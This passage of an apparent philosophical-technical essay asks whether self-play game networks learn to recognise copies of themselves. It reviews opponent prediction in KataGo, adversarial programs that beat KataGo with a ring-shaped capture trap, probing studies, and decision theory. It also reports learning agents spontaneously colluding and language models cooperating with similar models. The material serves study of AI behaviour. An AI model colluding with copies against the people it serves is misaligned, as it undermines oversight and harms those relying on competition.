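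### Opponent or environment

A network might also learn the copy's habits as regularities in its environment, without treating the copy as another agent. A turn-based game can look to the learner like a problem with only one agent, because the learner moves and then a new position appears. *GARIP* uses this simplification in its experiments, treating the opponent's reply as part of what follows the learner's move. The probability that a move leads to a given new position is then the probability that the opponent answers with the move that produces it. The learner's problem would be identical if dice chose the replies with the same probabilities.

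This is a good reason to doubt that self-play teaches a network that its opponent is an agent, but the network may still know how the opponent plays. Someone who believed that a chess program picked its moves with oddly weighted dice could still predict those moves very well, and the predictions would be about the program. Knowledge of the opponent's policy is likewise *de re*, meaning that it is about the opponent itself and does not depend on putting the opponent in the right category.

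Some designers train their networks to predict the opponent separately. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does, has an extra output for the opponent's next move. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained this output on the move probabilities that KataGo's search produced on the other side's next turn. In training, this prediction had 15 percent of the weight given to the prediction of the network's own move. Its only purpose is to improve what the rest of the network learns, and KataGo never uses it to choose a move. It seems to help. After about two days of training, a version without the extra output was 74 Elo points weaker, and Wu estimates that it needed about 30 percent more training to reach the same strength.

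The network has to predict the opponent's reply before making its own move, so an accurate prediction must account for both its own likely move and the opponent's answer. In self-play, both moves depend on the same policy, one turn apart. The network could still learn which replies follow which positions without representing that one policy is responsible for both moves. Wu remarks that the technique could also work with a single agent, by predicting the environment as if it were an "agent".

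Hernandez and colleagues found that predicting the opponent can also make a program worse. They trained small networks to play Connect Four against frozen versions of a different agent, with ten 48-hour runs of each method against each opponent. When they only added outputs that predicted the opponent's moves, a run of the plain method had an 80 percent chance of producing a better player than a run with the extra outputs. The predictions helped when the program also used them to plan its moves. A run of this version had about a 90 percent chance of beating a run of the plain method, and the chance rose to more than 97 percent when the program could consult the opponent's true policy.

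Players trained on the opponent's full move probabilities predicted the opponent more accurately than players trained only on the moves it actually made. In most comparisons, however, they won no more often.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from KataGo's because their networks predicted the opponent's move in the current position, whereas KataGo predicts the reply on the next turn. Another possible reason is that KataGo trains against itself. Whatever the network learns in order to choose its own moves also helps it predict its opponent's, so the extra task requires little extra capacity. The Connect Four networks had only about 27,000 weights and had to use some of them to learn a different agent's habits. Neither study tests this explanation, but training the same small network against its current copy and against a different agent of equal strength could.

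### Habits that self-play never reveals

The argument from the value function applies only to positions that occur in the training games, because training reduces the average error over those positions. The network still produces forecasts for other positions by extending what it has learned elsewhere, but no game result corrects them. In the trap example, the network stops setting the trap once the copy's error rate is low enough. It then sees few games that contain the trap, so if the copy later forgot the right reply, the stored value might stay at 0.1 for a long time.

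A trap that no copy ever tries is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to expose and train away the easily discovered weaknesses, leaving only those that are hard to find. They looked for these in KataGo by training another program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. They could not see KataGo's weights but could run its network on any position.

The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games when KataGo played at a superhuman level. It still won 72 percent when KataGo's search examined ten million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it beats KataGo by luring it into leaving a large, ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. Human experts learned the trick from the recorded games and used it against several superhuman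 programs.

After millions of games against itself, KataGo still made badly wrong forecasts in positions where its own policy would blunder. An outside opponent with much less training found this weakness, which KataGo's value function did not reflect. In self-play the opponent is a copy with the same weakness, so KataGo also lacked knowledge about its self-play opponent. Self-play did not correct the error because a player sets a trap only if it rates the trap highly or finds it by chance. If KataGo rates ring-shaped groups as safe, its copy does too, and neither has a reason to attack one.

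In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using hand-written positions that contained such groups as starting points for a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 percent. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against them. One won 65 percent of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, and another won 56 percent against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo's search ran 65,536 simulations per move. Both used variations on the same ring. A third adversary used a different method, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91 percent of its games against the 2023 network. This method worked less well when KataGo searched more.

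Tseng and colleagues also tried two defenses of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 81 percent of its games to a new one, which took less than 5 percent as much computing power to train. With eight times as much search, it lost only 4 percent of games to that adversary, but the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42 percent of games against it when it ran 65,536 simulations per move. In the other defense, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently, and trained it by self-play from scratch. A version of the original adversary, retrained to beat it, won 78 percent of games.

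As of 2024, defenses had made the attacks harder to carry out but had not removed the weakness. Because the weakness persisted when the network type changed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible. An agent that only plays an opponent of the same strength that reasons the same way may explore too little. They consider training against a varied population of opponents a promising alternative.

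Self-play pushes a network to predict accurately what happens when its policy plays itself, in the positions that policy usually reaches. In other positions, the network may predict its own policy's play less accurately than an outsider would.

### What researchers find inside the networks

Match results cannot show what form a network's information takes, so researchers have also looked at activations, the internal numbers a network computes in producing its output. The usual tool is a probe, a simple formula for estimating a particular fact from the activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes that take a weighted sum of a small number of activations. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, at each layer of the network and at many stages of training, with positions from 100,000 human games. For comparison, they also trained probes of the same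 kind on the network's input, and others to predict random numbers.

After 64,000 of the million training steps, probes from the tenth layer onward explained more than three quarters of the variation in evaluations by Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Another probe, more relevant here, tested for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on its next move. Its accuracy rose from layer to layer, and the paper concludes that the network represents both its own and its opponent's possible moves and their consequences.

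A threat of checkmate is a fact about the position, and it exists whether the opponent is AlphaZero, a grandmaster or a beginner who would overlook it. A probe that detects the threat therefore shows that the network represents what its opponent could do, which is different from what the opponent tends to do. To show that the network knows its opponent's policy, a probe would have to predict the copy's characteristic mistakes better than it predicts those of an unrelated program of the same strength.

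Probes also can't show that a network uses the information they find, a limitation the AlphaZero paper acknowledges. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested for such use in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), which studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. They gave Leela's network difficult puzzles and replaced its activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Around the middle of the network, the replacement did the most damage when it affected the square where Leela's own piece would land two turns later, after the opponent's reply. The average effect was large enough to lower the probability of the correct move from, for example, 50 percent to 13 percent. A probe could also identify Leela's later move from the activations with 92 percent accuracy.

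The square of the opponent's reply was not nearly as important. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. The reply may have been obvious in most of these puzzles, or Leela's first move may have looked just as good when the opponent's best reply was hidden. Cruz (2025) later found, in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, that Leela processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences, which have to include the opponent's moves. But in puzzles with a single best line, the right reply is the one any strong player would choose, so these experiments also reveal little about whether Leela has learned the habits of a particular opponent.

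Experiments with language models look more directly at what a network learns about a particular opponent's habits. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play simple games in which each player repeatedly chooses between two actions. The opponent followed a fixed strategy, such as choosing the first action 70 percent of the time, and the model saw the payoffs and all the earlier rounds. The researchers used probes to estimate the opponent's strategy from the model's activations just before it acted, and separately asked the model to describe the strategy. They also studied a poker game and a game about a hidden identity. The probes were more accurate than the model's own statements in four of the five tasks.

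The models made poor use of this information. If a model had always chosen the best reply to the strategy the probe detected, it would have earned more in about 95 percent of games. Llama 3.1 70B would have gained 96 percent of what it could have gained by knowing the opponent's true strategy. When the researchers altered the activations to indicate a different opponent, the models' choices in the two-action games shifted toward those they would make against such an opponent in about 70 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent by chance. Part of the problem was that the models preferred whichever action was labeled "A". GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model whose activations are not public, largely matched its actions to its stated beliefs when there were two actions but not when there were three.

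The result for the opponent's strategy is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple formula that used only the list of past actions did nearly as well as the probe. The strategy is close to the share of past rounds in which the opponent chose each action. But when the models had to decide which of two described types of opponent they were facing, probes on the larger models were right more than 75 percent of the time in the easiest version, while the formula was close to chance. Accuracy dropped below 65 percent when the opponent's strategy also depended on the type of round.

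These opponents were not copies, and the models learned about them from the prompt rather than from training against them. The study is still a reason for caution in reading probes, because knowledge, in the sense used here, has to guide behavior, and a probe can find information that hardly affects what a system does. The trap value does directly affect the network's choice, but it combines the opponent's habits with the player's own.

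### Whether the network represents an opponent

Self-play easily provides the causal contact that Lewis requires for *de re* belief. But for Ralph to have a belief about Ortcutt, something in Ralph's mind must also stand for Ortcutt, such as his memory of a man in a brown hat. It is less clear whether a self-play network has anything that stands for its opponent.

A network trained by self-play does represent its opponent in the current game. The input separates the opponent's pieces from the network's own, AlphaZero's later layers carry information about the opponent's threats, and KataGo has an output that predicts the opponent's reply. If that output gives a high probability to a move the opponent would never play, the network is wrong about that opponent.

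A policy shows the same tendencies in many different positions and games. Suppose an agent's opponent falls for a trap early in a game, and the agent, with its weights unchanged, then rates quite different traps more highly for the rest of that game. This would be good evidence that the agent represents how this opponent plays, separately from the position on the board. Training a network only against its current copy does little to encourage such a representation. The opponent's tendencies are the same in every game, apart from slow changes during training, so the network can encode them in its weights, just as it does the rules.

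An agent that also trains against older versions of itself, as OpenAI Five did, has more reason to work out during a game how its opponent tends to play, because its opponents vary more. An experimenter could test whether it does this by giving it the same position after two different histories, one with a cautious opponent and one with a reckless opponent, and comparing its forecasts of the opponent's next moves.

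A self-play network therefore meets the *de re* standard in a weak sense. It has information about the copy's policy that comes from that policy, and it applies this information to the other side in the game. It does not need a separate representation of the policy, and it could hardly contain a complete one, since a full model of the copy would be as large as the network itself. But recognition requires a link between two representations. Cappelen and Dever's shopper could discover that Clark Kent is Superman because he already had a notion of each. A network whose forecasts only reflect its opponent's habits has no separate representation of the opponent's policy that it could identify with its own.

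## Whether training rewards an agent for recognising itself

Training strengthens whatever raises an agent's reward, so self-play would tend to produce recognition if an agent that recognized its copy got more reward than one that did not. We can look for such an advantage by comparing how ordinary self-play changes a policy with how the policy would change if the agent treated its own choice as also determining its copy's choice.

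### What self-play holds fixed

J(θ, θ') is the expected payoff of a player with weights θ against an opponent with weights θ', averaged over both seats if they differ, as in chess. In self-play the two sets of weights are equal, but the update estimates the derivative of J in its first argument only, which is how the payoff would change if θ changed slightly and θ' stayed the same. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) accordingly describes self-play as training against a sequence of opponents of increasing strength. Each opponent is the agent's latest version, held fixed while the agent improves against it.

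An agent that took its choice to settle both sides would follow the total derivative instead, which measures how the payoff changes when both sets of weights move together:

d/dθ J(θ, θ) = ∂₁J(θ, θ) + ∂₂J(θ, θ)

Here ∂₁ is the effect of changing the agent's own weights and ∂₂ the effect of changing the copy's. Ordinary self-play uses only ∂₁.

In practice, ordinary self-play credits each side's moves only with that side's own result, whereas a learner that follows the total derivative has to credit each player's result to the moves of both. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans et al., 2024) proves that in symmetric games, where the payoffs do not depend on which seat a player takes, assigning credit this way is equivalent to self-play in which the two players share their rewards.

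### Three kinds of game

In a symmetric zero-sum game, J(θ, θ') = −J(θ', θ), so a player's expected payoff against an exact copy is zero whatever the weights are. The total derivative is therefore zero, and an agent that followed it would never improve, because every improvement would help its opponent just as much. AlphaZero learned everything it knew about winning from ∂₁, the derivative with respect to the player's own weights with the opponent's held fixed.

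This problem can arise by accident. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) analyzes a method that has a language model write several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the method scores each answer in both seats of a zero-sum game, the answer earns r in one seat and −r in the other, and the paper proves that the two contributions to the update always cancel exactly. The proof does not apply when separate copies of the policy play the two seats.

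In a common-payoff game, both players always receive the same reward, so J(θ, θ') = J(θ', θ). This makes ∂₁ and ∂₂ equal, and the total derivative is twice ∂₁. Ordinary self-play therefore already moves the policy in the direction that an agent choosing for both players would move it.

Recognising itself could still help an agent in such a game, in a way that neither derivative captures. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give an example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* in which both players get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. If the policy chooses *a* with probability p, the first derivative is 3p − 1 and the total derivative is 6p − 2. Both are negative when p is below one third, so small steps lead both players to *b*, where they get less than they would at *a*. An agent that knew it faced a copy and could compare whole policies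 would choose *a*.

The two derivatives can point in opposite directions when the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. If the agent cooperates with probability p and its copy with probability q, the agent's expected payoff is

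J(p, q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

The derivative in p is −1 − q, which is negative whatever the copy does. At p = q = 0.5 it is −1.5, so ordinary self-play makes the policy defect more. The derivative in q is 4 − p, or 3.5, which measures how much the agent gains as its copy cooperates more. The total derivative is the sum of the two, +2, which favors cooperation. An agent that followed the total derivative would end up always cooperating and earn 3 against its copy, while an agent trained by ordinary self-play ends up always defecting and earns 1.

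Aghajohari and colleagues added the total derivative to their main method, which trains an agent against a "detective", an opponent that learns the most profitable reply to whatever policy it faces. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with the addition learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then repeats the opponent's last move. Agents trained without it also copied the opponent's last move but opened by defecting, so they did not cooperate with themselves.

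These agents cooperated with their copies because the learner credited rewards differently, and nothing in the method requires an agent to represent that its opponent is a copy. An agent could also recognize its copy and still defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reports that many decision theorists consider defecting against a copy rational, since a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although the paper argues for cooperation. The figure of −1.5 therefore shows only that training in this game penalizes an agent for acting as if its choice settled the copy's choice, and not whether a self-play agent recognizes its copy.

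### When copies act alike

The calculation assumes that the copy's move is independent of the agent's. But two players with the same weights might tend to make the same move, in which case the agent's choice would be evidence about the copy's.

Suppose that each player cooperates half the time. If their choices are independent, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3. If their choices always match, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. In between, with a correlation of ρ, the averages are

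cooperate: 1.5 + 1.5ρ
defect: 3 − 2ρ

Cooperating earns more than defecting once ρ exceeds 3/7, the value at which the copies make the same move five times out of seven. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* mentions an opponent that matches the agent's action 90 percent of the time. With the payoffs used here, cooperating against such an opponent would earn 2.7 and defecting 1.4. The threshold rises with how often the policy cooperates, from near 1/3 when cooperation is rare to near 1/2 when it is almost constant.

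A learner can exploit such a correlation without any information about its source. The simplest policy-gradient method makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. In this game, its average update to p is proportional to the reward after cooperating minus the reward after defecting, which is −1.5 for independent choices and +2 for perfectly correlated ones. Because the method uses only the agent's own moves and rewards, it would produce the same cooperative policy if the opponent were a stranger whose moves happened to match for some other reason.

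Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, argues more generally that repeating whatever has worked well leads to the choices of evidential decision theory, which values an action by how well things are expected to go given that one takes it. An agent that has only averaged its past rewards can therefore act as if it had reasoned "my copy will do as I do".

It is less clear that self-play produces the necessary correlation. AlphaZero draws each move separately, so once the weights and the position are fixed, one player's draw carries no information about the other's. A shared observation does not help either. If two copies see the same coin and cooperate only on heads, their moves match, but a network that receives the coin as input learns a separate policy for heads. On heads the other copy cooperates, so defecting earns 5 instead of 3. The correlation can change what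 the learner favors only if it comes from something the network does not receive, such as a random seed that both players' draws share.

Copies that do not randomize would always choose the same action in the same situation. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, points out that this dependence between their actions persists even if the agent knows the code they share, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) mentions the idea of treating exact copies as fully under one's "logical control". But a learner has to try other actions to find out what they earn, and if each copy explores at its own random times, it usually explores alone. When both copies have been cooperating, the one that explores sees that defecting earns it 5 instead of 3. When both have been defecting, it sees that cooperating earns it 0 instead of 1. Both observations favor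 defection, even though the copies match almost all the time.

Bell and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If the estimates become accurate and the policy settles, every action the final policy takes is optimal given that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent that follows the same policy, the final policy is therefore an equilibrium strategy, and the only such strategy in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is to defect.

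Bell and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards the agent for having a certain policy. Action 2 always pays 5 more than action 1, but both pay 10 more if the predictor expects action 1. The predictor expects action 1 with the same probability that the policy chooses it. A policy that always takes action 1 therefore earns 10, and one that always takes action 2 earns 5. The agent can only settle on action 2, because it compares actions under its current policy rather than whole policies. They note that the problem becomes an ordinary one for reinforcement learning if the predictor instead forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy.

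Copies can learn to cooperate when they play repeatedly and remember the last round. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyze two players that share a table of eight numbers, the estimated values of cooperating and defecting after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. At first both players always defect, and the table overestimates what cooperation would earn. As they keep defecting, the estimate for defection falls below the estimate for cooperation. Because both players use the same table, in the version without random exploration they switch to cooperating in the same round, and the learner finds out what mutual cooperation earns.

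After alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the players settle on a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. Bertrand and colleagues prove this for a range of starting values and extend the proof to players that occasionally explore at random. Pavlov is an equilibrium of the repeated game if the players care enough about future rounds, so the result does not contradict that of Bell and colleagues. The players switch simultaneously because they share a table, but none of the table's eight numbers represents that fact.

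Learners can become correlated without being copies of each other. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study separate learners with separate estimates and no memory of earlier rounds. While both cooperate, each learns that cooperation earns a high reward. When one discovers that defecting earns even more, the other soon defects too, and the value of defection drops. The learners now rarely cooperate, so their high estimates of cooperation hardly change and eventually lead both back to it. The cycle disappears if a learner updates its estimates for all actions equally fast. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) similarly proves that, in a standard model of two competing sellers, learners cannot keep prices high if they consistently avoid strategies their experience shows to be inferior.

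Whether copies cooperate depends on details of the learning algorithm, such as how it explores and how fast it updates its estimates, so their cooperation is poor evidence that either recognizes the other.

### When telling copies from strangers pays

In ordinary self-play every opponent is a copy, so an agent gains nothing from distinguishing copies from other agents. Training against both can reward the distinction if they play differently enough to require different responses.

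Suppose a player faces the earlier choice between a safe line that wins 50 percent of the time and a trap. As in OpenAI Five's training, its opponent is a current copy in 80 percent of games and an older version in the rest. The copy falls for the trap 10 percent of the time and the older version 60 percent. If the player cannot tell them apart, the trap would win 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, or 20 percent of games, so it always plays safe and wins 50 percent. If it can tell them apart, it sets the trap only for older versions and wins 52 percent.

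The player earns the extra two points by knowing which opponent falls for traps. If the older version made errors as often as the copy, the player would not gain those points. When the opponent's random draws are independent of the agent's own, the payoff depends on how the opponent plays, not on whose policy it runs.

The situation changes if opponents respond to how similar the agent is to them. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies a single round of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player first sees a noisy measure of how much the two policies differ. In the simplest example, a policy is a threshold, and the player cooperates if the measure is at or below it. The measure is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 4 and the other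 player scores 0.

If both players set their threshold at 1, they always cooperate and earn 3. A player that lowers its threshold to 0.75 defects half the time, which raises its payoff by 0.5 on average. But this also makes it less similar to its opponent, which now defects a quarter of the time and so lowers the player's payoff by 0.75. Cooperating with similar players is therefore an equilibrium, and ∂₁ alone is enough to maintain it because the opponent reacts to the agent's policy.

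Training did not reach this equilibrium without help. The paper's experiments used neural networks and a more complicated version of the game, in which full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. Across 26 runs, two random networks that took turns improving against each other generally ended in mutual defection. If the opponent ignores the similarity number, defecting is the best reply, so neither network gains by being the first to use it.

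In 28 other runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against both an exact copy and randomly generated networks. All the trained networks learned to cooperate when the number was low and to move toward defection as it rose. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs still cooperated partially, and the average payoff across all runs was about −2.77. The first stage rewards a network for distinguishing copies from strangers, but the network is given the number that lets it do so. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that similarity signals can also induce cooperation between language models.

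### Working out whom one faces

Agents can also learn to infer what kind of opponent they face. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (February 2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which keep a running memory of the game, on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. In half the games, a network played another network that was also learning. In the other half, it played a fixed strategy defined by five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. No input identified the opponent, so the networks had to infer its type from the moves alone.

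The networks learned to cooperate with each other under two learning methods, each run ten times. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies from training, the networks ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but gave each network information about its opponent at the start of the game.

Weis and colleagues explain these results in steps, which they tested separately. A network trained only against the varied fixed strategies learned to adapt well to whichever strategy it faced within a game, which made it exploitable. A second network, trained against a frozen version of the first, learned to play so that the first adapted by cooperating and the second got more than its share. When two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. With one of the two learning methods this step was unstable,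 and some pairs later went back to defecting. If a network is given its opponent's identity from the start, it does not need to infer it from the moves, and the process does not start.

The study shows that a varied set of opponents can make an agent learn during a game how its opponent tends to play. But the two learning networks had separate weights, so neither faced a copy of itself. The networks inferred whether their opponent followed a fixed strategy or adapted to them.

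### Why "type A" would serve as well as "me"

The identity information in that experiment was a list of numbers. For an opponent with a fixed strategy, the list gave the logarithms of the strategy's move probabilities. For another learning network, every number was zero. The zeros do not describe a learner, so they could identify one only because they regularly appeared with opponents of that kind. Another unused code would have worked as well.

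The same is true of a signal that marks copies. Suppose a network sees the word "me" whenever it faces a copy of itself and "stranger" otherwise, and learns to play differently in the two cases. If it were retrained from scratch with the words "type A" and "type B" instead, the opponents, their moves and the payoffs would be the same, so a network that learned how type A plays would get exactly as much reward as one that learned how "me" plays. This also holds for a cue that the network picks up by itself, such as a typical opening. Reward can teach the network to distinguish opponents by how they play, but it does not favor also learning that one group runs the network's own policy.

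A designer could change this by making the copy's play depend on something new about the agent's own policy in every game. The recognition test described earlier did this with a temporary rule that binds every player running the agent's policy. Suppose training included a different rule of this kind in each game, with both copies and strangers as opponents. Fixed habits for type A would no longer be enough, because type A would play differently under each rule. An agent would earn more if it had learned that any rule that binds its own policy also binds type A. The label would still be arbitrary, but the agent would now be using it to mean "runs my policy". If it could also apply kinds of rules it had never met in training, it would pass the test.

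None of the training regimes described so far includes games like these. Under those regimes, a network that recognizes its copy can earn the same reward as one that treats the copy as type A. Which solution the network learns then depends on factors other than reward, such as which is easier to learn from what it already computes. Self-play could therefore still produce recognition as a by-product of learning to play well.

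## Ways in which knowledge of the policy might become recognition

A network might learn to recognize its copy as a by-product of learning to predict well, even if it is never rewarded for recognition. There is an argument that this could never happen, but there are also at least four ways it might.

### The argument that it cannot

Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, argues that no amount of third-person information gives a system a first-person perspective. He compares this to Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". His example is an AI that runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, learns to predict data from the internet, and has nothing in its model of the world marked as itself. It may learn from the news that an AI project uses this supercomputer, and it may model the project's AI in some detail to predict further news, but it will not conclude that this AI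 is "me". Byrnes says that if someone held a giant mirror up to the system, told it what kind of AI the mirror shows, and asked how scientists could improve such a thing, it would answer as it would about any other machine.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that a system can often predict the world better if it knows that it affects the world, so capable predictors may well form models of themselves. He agreed that a predictor with no concept of itself would probably be safe, but thought that nobody knows how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a given system will be one. Byrnes later conceded part of this in a correction to one of his examples, Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that searches through all computable explanations of the data and favors simple ones. The method selects a program to make the predictions, and it is not obvious that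 this program would lack a concept of itself. Similarly, in self-play the learner has no concept of itself, but the weights it produces might.

Byrnes is right about the logic, since Lewis's gods know every third-person fact and still do not know which god they are. But a network gets its abilities from training, which keeps whatever reduces the error, rather than from deduction. If connecting facts about "the AI in Mexico" to the network's own output reduced the error, training could install that connection without a valid argument for it. The connection would be of little use to a system that only predicts what other people wrote, but more useful to a game player, because its moves affect everything it observes afterwards.

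Byrnes makes an exception for traditional reinforcement learning agents, which count as self-aware in his sense because their models include a special concept of their own actions. A player gets this first-person starting point from acting, so it would lack only the belief that its opponent's policy is the same as its own.

This is nearly right, but a player can mark an action as its own without knowing its own policy. A driver knows whether he is braking, yet he may never have noticed that he brakes late. If the driver ahead of him also brakes late, he will not notice the similarity. Likewise, AlphaZero's search keeps a separate estimate for each move the player could make now, but these estimates do not describe how the player tends to act in other positions. To recognize its copy, a player still needs an idea of how it acts itself, an idea of how its opponent acts, and a reason to connect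 the two.

### Predicting the opponent with one's own network

An agent can link its own policy to its model of another player by using the same network for both. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called Self Other-Modeling, in which an agent works out another player's goal by finding the goal that would have led the agent itself to make the same moves. The method applies to games in which two players see the whole board, each has a private goal, and the rewards depend on both goals.

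To choose an action, the agent computes

(π, V) = f(s_self, z_self, z_other; θ)

where s_self is the board with the agent marked as the one to act, z_self is its goal, z_other is its current guess at the other player's goal, and θ are the weights. The outputs are the move probabilities π and the value V. To interpret the other player, the agent runs the same weights with the roles exchanged:

f(s_other, z_other, z_self; θ)

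The program works out which moves the agent itself would make in the other player's place if its goal were z_other, the program's guess at the other player's goal. After the other player moves, the program adjusts z_other by gradient descent, usually in ten small steps, to make the actual move more probable. The weights change only when the game ends.

Raileanu and colleagues tested the method on three small grid games. In the first, two partners collect coins of three colors. Each partner has a color, and coins of either partner's color raise the shared reward, while coins of the third color lower it. Agents using the method collected clearly more coins of their partner's color than of the penalized color. Agents trained with three other methods collected both kinds equally often. Two of these methods predicted the partner's next move correctly about half the time, but their agents did not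 use the predictions to learn which coins to avoid.

In the second game, which was competitive, two players needed overlapping ingredients for different recipes, and there were only enough for one player to finish. The method won about 75 to 80 percent of games against each of the three others, which won 15 to 20 percent. It lost by a large margin to agents that received the opponent's true goal. In the third game, one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through. The method's advantage was smaller in this game, because an agent can only interpret a partner's behavior through its own policy after it has learned both jobs. Across the three games, the agents settled on the correct goal in roughly 60 to 80 percent of episodes.

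These agents use their own policy to predict what the other player will do, but their designers made that choice for them. The program uses θ both to choose its own actions and to predict the other player's, whatever the evidence. It therefore models every player as if that player shared its policy, as AlphaZero did with Stockfish. The players had separate weights, so none of them was facing a copy of itself. The method worked because they had learned to play in similar ways, and Raileanu and colleagues leave modeling players unlike oneself to future work.

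Training might produce a similar link without a designer. A network like KataGo's, which has to choose its own moves and also predict its opponent's, could save capacity by using the same internal machinery for both, with the players' roles swapped. An experimenter could test for this by disabling the parts of the network that produce a particular habit in its own play, then checking whether it also stops predicting that habit in its opponent. Shared machinery would link the two policies, but the link would count as recognition only if it switched off when the opponent was a different agent, and a network that trains only against copies never learns when to do that.

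### Noticing that the moves match

The opponent's moves could tell an agent whether the connection holds. If its own policy predicts them better than a rival hypothesis does, that is evidence that the opponent runs its policy. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

odds after n moves = prior odds × (q₁/r₁) × (q₂/r₂) × … × (qₙ/rₙ)

Here qₜ is the probability the agent's own policy gives to the opponent's tth move, and rₜ is the probability of the same move under the rival hypothesis, for example that the opponent is an unrelated program of the same strength.

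Suppose that the agent's own policy gives the opponent's moves a probability of 0.5 on average, and the rival hypothesis gives them 0.4. (These are geometric averages, because Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of successive moves.) Each move then favors the hypothesis that the opponent is a copy by an average factor of 1.25, and 20 moves favor it by about 87 to 1. An agent that began with odds of 1 to 99 against facing a copy would put the chance at about 47 percent after those 20 moves, and at about 99 percent after 40.

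A recurrent network could do this by keeping a single number in its memory and adding log(q/r) to it after every move. AlphaZero could gather little evidence, because its input shows only the last seven moves. At most four of those are the opponent's, which at the same rate gives odds of about 2.4 to 1.

An older version of the agent is much harder to rule out than a stranger. If the older version gives the moves an average probability of 0.49 instead of 0.5, it takes about 220 moves to reach the same ratio of 87 to 1. Within one game, an agent could often learn that its opponent comes from its own training run, but seldom that the opponent has exactly the same weights.

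The calculation requires q, so the agent must know how it would have moved in the opponent's place. AlphaZero can partly estimate this easily because its search already assigns probabilities to the opponent's replies, although the program never checks them against the reply that follows. But these probabilities come from the network alone, whereas a copy of AlphaZero would choose its move by searching. To find out what it would have played, AlphaZero would have to run a second search from the opponent's earlier position, which would roughly double its computation.

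Hidden information makes q harder to compute. In poker, a player's bet depends on cards that the opponent cannot see. Suppose an agent bets with 90 percent of its strong hands and 10 percent of its weak ones, and 30 percent of hands are strong. If the agent cannot see its opponent's cards, the probability that a copy of itself would bet is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34 percent. To compute this, the agent needs to know how it would play every hand that the opponent might hold.

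The rival probability r is less obviously a problem, but an agent that has only ever played copies of itself has no basis for estimating how a stranger would play. When a move is clearly best, every strong player makes it, so q and r are both close to 1 and the move doesn't help the agent tell a copy from a stranger. The informative moves are the agent's peculiarities, and it can recognize them as peculiar only if it has some idea of what others do instead. Training against varied opponents would help, even though the agent would meet copies of itself less often.

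Matching moves are also evidence only that the opponent plays like the agent, which is not enough for recognition. A program trained to imitate the agent would match its moves just as well, but would not obey a new rule that restricts the agent's policy. To conclude that the opponent runs its own policy, the agent must consider that possibility and prefer it to other explanations of the matching moves.

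### Predicting oneself together with the world

A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment, including any other players in it, and treats its own action as something it sets from outside. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents whose hypotheses also cover themselves. Each hypothesis is a "universe" λ, which gives two kinds of probability:

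λ(a | h), the probability that the agent does a after the history h
λ(e | h, a), the probability that it then observes e

The agent starts with a weight w(λ) for every universe and predicts with their weighted average. After each action or observation, it increases the weights of the universes that predicted that action or observation well. Its own actions are therefore evidence about the world, including other agents.

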